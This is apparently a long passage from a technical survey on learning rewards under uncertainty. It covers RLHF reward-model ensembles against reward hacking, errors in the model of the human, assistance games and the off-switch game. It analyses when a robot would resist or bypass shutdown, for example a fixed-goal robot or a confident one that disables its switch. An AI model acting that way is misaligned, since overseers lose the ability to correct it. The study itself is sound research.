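They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the formula gave +1 at the target, +0.1 on dirt and −0.2 on grass. The robot's later map was 5% lava. The robot had no lava detector and perceived each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, so the formula gave lava squares arbitrary values.

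A robot that literally followed the formula entered lava in a larger share of runs than one that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst of those it sampled. All the methods did worse when the formula used the output of a terrain classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as a target.

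In another version, two sensors agreed about every terrain on the designer's map, but on the later map one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot could not tell from the designer's formula which sensor to trust, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

The planner worked best when it took the worst case separately at each step. A single sampled reward function then only had to give a low reward to one kind of terrain. When the planner used one reward function for the whole path, some sample had to give a low reward to every kind at once.

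### Caution needs a baseline

Evidence about rewards often leaves an additive constant undetermined. In the lawn example, adding 10 to the reward of both routes when the lawn is harmful changes the worst case, but not the owner's choice probabilities or the regret of either route.

| | Crossing | Going round |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lawn | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful lawn, original numbers | −8 | 0 |
| Harmful lawn, 10 added | 2 | 10 |

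With the original numbers, the worst outcome is −8 for crossing and 0 for going round, so a worst-case planner goes round. After the addition, the worst outcomes are 2 and 0, so the planner crosses. A planner that uses the mean reward is unaffected, because the difference between the two means is still 0.39.

The remedy is to pick a reference outcome and give it the same value under every reward function. In the original numbers, that outcome is going round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references: the starting state, the average behaviour on the designer's map, and a measure of the total reward available. A robot that uses the starting state tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. The average behaviour on the designer's map worked best, probably because the robot could usually find a similar path on the new map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right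 choice of reference to depend on the situation.

BROIL's margin over the demonstrator is another such reference. The owner crossed the lawn, so crossing has a margin of 0 under both reward functions. Going round has a margin of −2 if the lawn is harmless and +8 if it is harmful. Its average margin in the worst 10% of cases is −2, so the robot crosses even at λ = 0. Caution here means copying the owner, which is sensible only if the owner rarely makes mistakes.

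### Uncertain reward models for language models

In RLHF, a language model may exploit errors in the learned reward model. A common defence is to train several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives one formula that covers the main ways of doing this.

Suppose n reward models give an output the scores r₁ to rₙ. An imaginary adversary chooses weights qᵢ for the models to make the weighted average as low as possible, but pays k times the KL divergence from equal weights. The effective reward is

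r̃ = min over q of [Σ qᵢrᵢ + k Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ)].

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one model to another leaves the total unchanged, so rᵢ + k log(nqᵢ) must have the same value v for every model. This gives qᵢ = exp((v − rᵢ)/k)/n. Because the weights add up to one,

v = −k log[(1/n) Σ exp(−rᵢ/k)].

The total is a weighted average of terms that all equal v, so v is the effective reward r̃. It can also be expanded as

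r̃ = mean − variance/(2k) + (third central moment)/(6k²) − …

When k is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from deviating and r̃ is the mean. As k approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and r̃ is the minimum. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the series stops after the variance term. These cases correspond to the three rules that Coste and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the mean, the worst case, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

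The lawn posterior after one crossing shows how the exact formula and the variance rule can differ.

| k | Exact effective reward of crossing | Mean − variance/(2k) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.44 | −0.28 |
| 1 | −6.17 | −6.35 |
| 0.5 | −7.09 | −13.10 |

The variance rule isn't cautious enough at k = 10, because it ignores the long tail of losses. At k = 0.5 it gives a value below −8, which is worse than any outcome the robot considers possible.

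The paper suggests setting k equal to the weight of RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the baseline model, which saves the user from tuning another number, though it acknowledges that the two play different roles. It also recommends the variance rule for small ensembles because they can't measure the higher terms accurately. With five models, however, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

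This formula is cautious because of the adversary, not because of Bayes' rule. The paper also derives an optimistic version, k log[(1/n) Σ exp(rᵢ/k)], by treating high reward as evidence that an output is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. At k = 10, this version gives crossing the lawn a value of 0.93, which is higher than the mean.

### Tests of reward penalties

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave clearly different scores to one simple answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues multiply RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance of the reward, so the language model can move further where the reward models agree. In a simulated choice between three options, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than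 the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

They state that the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(R/(bσ²)), where π₀ is the starting policy, R the estimated reward, σ² its variance and b a constant. This can't be right, because adding a constant to every reward would change the policy. Solving their problem exactly gives

π = π₀ exp((R − m)/(bσ²) − 1),

where m makes the probabilities add up to one and so acts as a baseline. The training algorithm is unaffected because it doesn't use the formula.

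Banerjee and colleagues then trained 80 language-model policies with the new penalty and 80 with the usual one, for each of several combinations of language model and reward model. The final rewards varied less with the new penalty. But the algorithm doesn't hold the average strength of the penalty fixed, so where the variance is above 1, the new penalty also keeps policies closer to their starting point. This could explain part of the reduced variation in rewards.

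*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides another test. Its reward model estimates, at each step of a solution, the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. The model tends to overestimate this probability because its training labels often come from a stronger language model than the one that later uses it. To correct this, Qiao and colleagues train an ensemble, give more weight to members that are reliable on similar problems, and multiply each weight by exp(−rᵢ/k), as the adversary does.

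The language model generated 16 answers to each problem, and the reward model picked one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for a standard reward model. Without the shift towards lower scores, accuracy was 55.7%, so the shift added about 0.8 percentage points. That is similar to the variation between training runs, though accuracy improved on all four benchmarks.

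Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found no clear benefit from penalties. Five reward models scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, 44 of which had at least one correct candidate. The minimum rule and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean and 9 for the best single reward model. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the small language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems.

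Researchers have also extended penalties to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to the rewards implied by an ensemble of DPO-trained models.

Another kind of caution keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can lead to more reward hacking in later training. They trained a model with DPO at three levels of closeness to the original, then trained each version further on a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the first stage became more conservative. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one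 time in six. The experiment also didn't test penalties for uncertain rewards.

### Errors that all the models share

Penalties for disagreement only work if the models disagree where they are wrong. Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a part that all J models share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent, with variances S and V respectively,

variance of the average model's error = S + V/J,

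expected disagreement = V(J − 1)/J.

With five models and V = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whether S is 0 or 1. But the variance of the average error is 0.2 when S is 0 and 1.2 when S is 1.

The scores alone aren't enough to identify the shared error. Adding any function h of the output to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation based on the scores can distinguish the two situations. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence, such as checked answers, or further assumptions.

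Searching for high scores makes reward errors more harmful, because it favours outputs whose scores are too high. Suppose the error in the reward models' average score has variance v and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Picking the best-scoring of K outputs then overstates quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. This bound more than doubles between K = 2 and K = 32. Increasing the number of models, J, reduces only V/J, the part of v that comes from their independent errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

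Length bias is a plausible example of a shared error, since reward models often learn to score longer answers higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* tries to prevent such errors by changing the reward model itself. The modified model represents each answer with a few non-negative features and pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. On test pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard model. With 40,000 training examples and a small base model, its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74.2%, compared with 68.8% for one standard model and 69.9% for an ensemble.

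A Bayesian posterior has the same weakness when every sampled reward function omits the same feature. If the robot's features don't distinguish the flower bed from the lawn, after three crossings of the lawn the robot would cross the bed at every value of λ, including zero.

### The cost of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. In the lawn example, a robot that goes round the lawn after seeing one crossing gives up 0.39 in expected return, and it loses 2 on every trip if the lawn is harmless. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what is at stake. Brown and colleagues contrast a car facing an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum facing an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

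Asking the owner could avoid this loss, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be important. But whether a robot has a reason to ask also depends on λ. Acting after an error-free answer has an average return of 1.68 and a return of 0 in the worst 10% of cases, so the BROIL objective values it at 1.68λ. Without an answer, a robot with λ below 0.953 goes round, which is worth 0. At λ = 0.9 the answer is therefore worth 1.51, compared with 1.29 for a robot that plans with the mean. At λ = 0 the answer is worth nothing, because the return in the worst 10% of cases is 0 with or without it. A robot that considers only the tail would therefore not cross the lawn, and would not ask whether it could if asking lowered its return even slightly.

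## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Regret bounds, questions and cautious plans all depend on the posterior, and the posterior depends on a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward function.

In the lawn example, suppose the owner's rationality coefficient β is 0.25, but the robot assumes it is 1. The robot then expects the owner almost never to cross a harmful lawn by mistake, when this owner would do so 12% of the time.

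| After one crossing | Robot assumes β = 0.25 (correct) | Robot assumes β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| Expected regret if the robot crosses | 1.29 | 0.003 |
| Detours needed to change the robot's mind | 1 | 4 |

The expected regret is also the most the overconfident robot can expect to gain from its owner's answer, so it has almost no reason to ask.

More data would correct this mistake, because the owner goes round a harmful lawn 88% of the time. But if the owner's β were 0.1, more data would make things worse, because the owner would cross a harmful lawn on 31% of trips. A robot that assumes β = 1 treats each crossing as evidence of about 2,600 to 1 that the lawn is harmless, and each detour as evidence of only 8 to 1 that it is harmful. If the owner crosses on more than about 21% of trips, the robot therefore becomes more and more certain that the lawn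 is harmless. Brown and Niekum's regret bounds failed for a similar reason when the β they assumed was too high for noisy demonstrators.

### Systematic mistakes

A wrong β is a wrong estimate of how much random error people make, but people also make systematic errors. Suppose the person in the washing example considers only immediate reward, which is −1 for hanging out the washing and 5 for using the dryer. With β = 1, this person uses the dryer on 99.8% of washdays, even though hanging the washing out has the higher return.

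A robot that assumes a far-sighted person will misread this. It might compare this household with the other household from the first section, where a dryer load is worth 7. Under the robot's model, each use of the dryer is about three times as probable in the other household, so after ten uses the odds are about 55,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong household. With the correct, short-sighted model, the odds would hardly have changed.

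*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the effect of errors in the model of the human. The study used simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so the inferred reward can't be checked against it. The researchers produced different kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the planning calculation at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Resulting irrationality |
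|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random mistakes (the Boltzmann model) |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Rewards | Overweighting losses |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring mainly about the best moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness |

In the first tests, the robot had the correct model of the person, including the degree of irrationality. In small random decision processes, every type of irrationality except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the person's behaviour *more* informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour.

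A robot can learn less from a more rational human, as Chan and colleagues found in a driving test. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars, however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, which reveals the preference. The robot had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, and was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Giving each function equal probability would score 1.39. The robot scored 0.69 with a driver who planned three steps ahead but 1.38 with one who planned seven steps ahead, so it learned almost nothing from the second driver.

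The robot did much worse when it assumed Boltzmann rationality no matter how the person was actually irrational. This assumption damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and in some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

The model doesn't have to be perfect, however. Knowing the type of irrationality but not its degree was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. It even helped to model the wrong kind of short-sightedness, mistaking a limited planning horizon for steep discounting or vice versa. But each simulated person had only one kind of irrationality, while real people have a mixture.

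### How quickly errors grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and the assumed ones, and used the single best-fitting reward function instead of a posterior.

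In the worst case, a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. Under certain reward functions, this person is unusually likely to choose the exact angles in the demonstrations. These spikes in probability are so narrow that they barely affect the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

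They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

This requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, with a curvature of at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

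The bound can be very loose when c is small. Suppose the reward for crossing the lawn can be any number from −8 to 2 and is actually −8, and the robot assumes β = 1 when the owner's β is 0.25. Then c is about 0.0003, and the bound on the squared error is about 3,500, although the squared error can't exceed 100. With unlimited data the robot would infer a reward of −2, for a squared error of 36.

In experiments on three grids, the simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the model of the person was small. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

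Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the robot's model of the human from near-optimal play towards this policy, the reward error fell steadily. This supports working on better models, but the test was favourable because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad and each change moved the model directly towards the true policy.

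### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors the Boltzmann model can tolerate if the robot has unlimited data and can choose any reward function. The table shows what the inferred reward is guaranteed to get right in the original environment.

| What the robot gets wrong | Best policies | Ranking of all policies |
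|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most common | Yes | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The transition probabilities | No | No |

A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none of these errors.

A wrong β has the same effect as rescaling the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also explains, so it can be harmless if the robot is able to infer the rescaled reward. A robot that assumes β = 1 and watches an owner with β = 0.1 on a harmful lawn would then infer a reward of −0.8 instead of −8, and would correctly go round. The robot in the lawn example went wrong because the example allows only +2 and −8, and +2 fits the owner's behaviour better. Even when rescaling is possible, the robot will underestimate the regret from crossing by a factor of ten,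 which matters if it uses a regret threshold to decide when to stop asking.

A wrong discount factor is more troublesome. Suppose someone hates hanging out washing (a reward of −181) but loves fetching it in one step later (208), and using the dryer has a reward of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, hanging the washing out is worth 6.2, so it is the better choice. With 0.89 it is worth 4.1, so the person will usually choose the dryer. A robot that assumes 0.9 would conclude from this behaviour that the dryer is better, although at 0.9 the person's rewards favour hanging the washing out.

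In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a reward error of 0.5.

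Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. The two results are compatible because that bound is also proportional to the largest allowed reward, and Skalse and Abate set no limit on rewards in their proof. With the original washing rewards, changing the discount factor by 0.01 changes the value of hanging the washing out by only 0.08. A prior that makes enormous rewards improbable therefore gives some protection, as long as it does not exclude the true reward function.

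Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can produce an error close to 1. An error that large sometimes does little harm. For example, an owner who values crossing at 0.01 and one who values it at −0.01 both cross about half the time, and their rankings are exact opposites, but a robot that confused them would lose only 0.01 per trip.

### Separating values from irrationality

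These results all compare the assumed model with how a person really chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never show how a person really chooses.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy, p(R). An observer sees only the policy. Any reward function can explain any policy if the planner is strange enough, and observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

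In the lawn example, the robot's inference depends heavily on the planner it assumes. Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to have β = 0.25 or β = −0.25, where a negative β means the owner tends to choose the *worse* action. One crossing leaves the probability of harm at exactly 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.60.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. They find three absurd pairs that take hardly any more code than the policy itself:

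- a person with no preferences, whose planner always produces the observed policy
- a person who gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and maximises it
- a person who gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and minimises their reward.

If we reverse the sign of the true reward function and make the planner seek low rewards, the resulting planner and reward function are also about as simple as the true pair. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

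The claim that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones is the less secure part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate, that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes.

One reply is that the true pair could be complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. If behaviour comes from goals and imperfect planning, the shortest program for the policy may already contain both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one because they would have to compute the policy first. Critics of the conjecture also point out that similar reasoning would stop physicists from separating laws of nature from initial conditions, since a "law" could list everything that happens.

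The comparison with physics has limits because a robot needs to do more than predict behaviour, which absurd pairs do perfectly well. It also needs to know which part of the explanation is the goal it should serve, and the brain may not have separate parts for goals and planning. The reply also doesn't rule out the reversed pair, since a program that minimises is about as short as one that maximises.

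Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs some "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they plan, which it can't learn from observation. They think a few simple ones may be enough, because people often agree about each other's mistakes and so must share such assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one possible assumption, but a good fit to the data does little to confirm it. Skalse and Abate note that the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability if the reward function is unrestricted.

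### Inferring how reliable people are

One remedy for a wrong β is to infer β along with the reward. If the robot gives β = 0.25 and β = 1 equal prior probability, one crossing lowers the probability of harm to 0.07, and the 0.95-VaR of crossing stays at 8.

The robot can learn more about β from choices whose rewards it already knows. For example, if a shortcut is worth 2 to the owner, the owner should take it on about 12 of 20 trips if β is 0.25, and on about 18 if β is 1. This assumes that the owner is equally reliable when the robot doesn't know the rewards, and makes mistakes at random.

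Steinhardt and Evans show what happens when a person's mistakes are systematic. In their example, someone has nine days to do a tedious but important task and leaves it until the last day. A model that infers both the reward and the amount of random noise is very confident after six days that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly the prior. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present, never becomes confident in the wrong answer, but its designer had to think of including that bias.

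Machines could try to learn the biases from data instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that an earlier attempt to do this in a separate step ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Allowing for habits

The Boltzmann model treats repeated choices as independent, so after ten crossings the probability of harm is less than one in ten million. But the owner may have picked the route once and then followed it out of habit. If so, ten crossings provide no more evidence than one, and the probability should stay at 0.16. Brown and Niekum remove repeated actions, which has the same effect.

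Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model habits by assuming that people choose a whole policy, with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected return of π).

Each observed action then changes the robot's beliefs about the person's policy. If someone walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row, this model predicts the same route on the fifth day, while the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest one.

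Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It predicted their actions far better than the Boltzmann model and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. But the reward was known in these tests, so they don't show that the method improves reward inference. The method also assumes that people are close to optimal.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume a fixed policy, but a person's behaviour changes while they are still learning a task.

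### Demonstrations meant to teach

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who chooses a demonstration j to convey a reward function R:

P(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α.

Here P(R | j) is the posterior of an observer who thinks the person is simply doing the task, and α controls how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations.

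Ho and colleagues tested the model with two groups of people. One group did a task for points, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner could learn from watching. In a grid with three possible goals, the people teaching a partner more often took paths that ruled out the other goals.

In another grid, some colours of tile were safe and others deducted points. People who were just doing the task walked straight to the goal. Teachers made detours over the safe coloured tiles and sometimes went back and forth between them. Even a standard IRL algorithm, which treated this as ordinary behaviour, learned more accurate rewards from the teachers.

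A robot that knows it is being taught can draw stronger conclusions. With α = 5, an owner who is teaching crosses a harmless lawn 99% of the time and a harmful one less than 0.1% of the time, so one crossing lowers the probability of harm to 0.0006. But if the robot assumes it is being taught when the owner is just walking home, the probability should still be 0.16, and the robot has made much the same mistake as if it had set β too high.

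## Why an agent unsure of its reward has a reason to defer

If the owner knows that the robot is learning, the owner's best behaviour depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on what the owner is trying to do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The game expresses Russell's three principles mathematically, and it gives a robot that is unsure of its reward a reason to let people stop it.

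### Assistance games

An assistance game has states, transition probabilities and a discount factor, like any Markov decision process, but both the person and the robot choose actions. The reward is R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the person's action, b is the robot's action and θ stands for the person's preferences. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the person sees the value of θ. At each step they observe each other's actions and receive the same reward.

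The robot therefore works to increase the person's reward without adopting the person's desires. If it sees someone drink coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for them, not to want it. The person has a reason to teach the robot, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, an expert demonstrator working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while the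 demonstrator working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

To find the best pair of policies, one can imagine a coordinator who gives both players their instructions before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state is hidden. They also prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. The calculation is still large, because the coordinator has to choose an action for the person under every possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 possible reward functions, there are 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) such plans for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person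 has full information. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

Real people do not follow a coordinator's instructions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows that the robot can learn as fast as possible if people use their actions purely as a code for their preferences, but that there is no limit to how badly it can do if it decodes those actions wrongly.

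### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to change a robot's goal so that it would accept being switched off, but at best this made the robot indifferent to being switched off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead make the robot uncertain about the goal. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It has three options:

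- act at once, bypassing the person, for a value of U
- switch itself off, for a value of 0
- announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either let it go ahead, for a value of U, or switch it off, for a value of 0.

Without the person's help, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over its posterior. A rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, so waiting is at least as good as the better of the other two options.

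The size of the advantage follows from splitting U into gains and losses, E[U] = E[max(U, 0)] − E[max(−U, 0)]. If the robot would otherwise act, waiting saves it the expected losses. If it would otherwise switch off, waiting earns it the expected gains. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the two:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]).

This is the value of the information in the person's decision. It is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

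In the lawn example, switching off counts as going round, with a value of 0. After one crossing, acting is worth 0.39 and deferring to a rational owner is worth 0.84 × 2 = 1.68. The difference, 1.29, equals the value of an error-free answer in the section on choosing questions. The last column of the table shows how often the owner can answer wrongly before deferring stops being the best option.

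| Crossings seen | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational owner | Advantage over the best alternative | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.93 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The result depends on several premises.

- The robot's only aim is to maximise U for the person.
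- The person knows U and knows what the robot is planning. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when each of them sees only part of the situation.
- The person lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is positive, and the robot knows this.
- Waiting costs nothing. After three crossings, a delay that cost more than 0.06 would be enough to make the robot act at once.
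- The robot has no other way to learn about U. If it had one, it might disable the switch, find out the answer and then decide for itself.

The benefit of waiting also depends on the person's choice being related to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.20 after one crossing, half the value of acting. A robot that treats its owner's choice as a random event unrelated to U therefore has no reason to wait.

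The robot must also be uncertain about its reward to have a reason to defer. A robot that is certain the lawn is harmless expects a reward of 2 from crossing. If it believes the owner is perfectly rational, waiting for the owner's decision is also worth 2, so it has no preference between the two. If it thinks there is any chance that the owner will switch it off by mistake, it prefers to cross without waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person first sends the robot information about their preferences. When the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

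### An owner who makes mistakes

The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Suppose the owner in the lawn example is Boltzmann-rational when answering, with β = 0.25. The owner allows a harmless crossing 62% of the time and a harmful one 12% of the time. After one crossing, deferring is worth 0.89 and acting is worth 0.39, so the robot should wait. After two, deferring is worth 1.17 and acting is worth 1.65, so the robot should cross without asking. After two crossings, it would still defer if the owner answered more carefully than they walk, with β above about 0.88.

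For a Gaussian belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of deferring = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Subtracting the value of the best guess from both sides of the Gaussian identity E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)] gives the formula. The formula's first term is the benefit of the connection between corrections and U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the value that corrections would lose if they were unrelated to U.

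Even with a rational person, the advantage of deferring can become very small. It is about 0.40σ when μ is zero, 0.083σ when μ is one standard deviation from zero, and 0.0085σ when μ is two standard deviations away. A small delay or an occasional human mistake is therefore enough to make a fairly confident robot stop deferring.

A designer might respond by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this makes the robot less useful. Suppose the designer fixes the probability of harm at 0.5 and the robot has seen three crossings. If the owner answers wrongly 10% of the time, the robot will always defer, which loses about 0.15 per trip compared with crossing at once. If the owner answers wrongly 30% of the time, the robot will always go round and lose 1.93 per trip. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty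 matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the Gaussian and Boltzmann assumptions. They treat a wrong answer as a rational choice by someone with the opposite preferences, and reduce the robot's decision to five numbers:

- p, the probability that U is positive
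- g and l, the average gain when U is positive and the average loss when it is negative
- r and q, the probabilities that the person answers correctly in each of those cases.

Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)l, and deferring is worth

prg − (1 − p)(1 − q)l.

The published theorem has q in place of 1 − q, but its proof uses the correct expression. Deferring is better than acting if

(1 − p)ql > p(1 − r)g,

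so the losses that the person prevents must outweigh the gains that the person blocks by mistake. The person's wrong approvals don't count against deferring here, because a robot that acted at once would have done the same harm. After two crossings, a robot should defer to an owner who always stops harmful crossings as long as the owner blocks fewer than 15% of harmless ones. If the owner never blocks a harmless crossing, it should defer even if the owner stops only a few harmful ones.

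Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any belief and any pattern of mistakes, but it holds only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the size of the gain or loss. Suppose U is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and the person blocks the smaller gain half the time but never the larger one. The formula gives deferring a value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, but the true value is 4.75. The formula therefore undervalues deferring to people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The lawn example avoids this problem because it has only one possible gain and one possible loss.

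### When the robot should disobey

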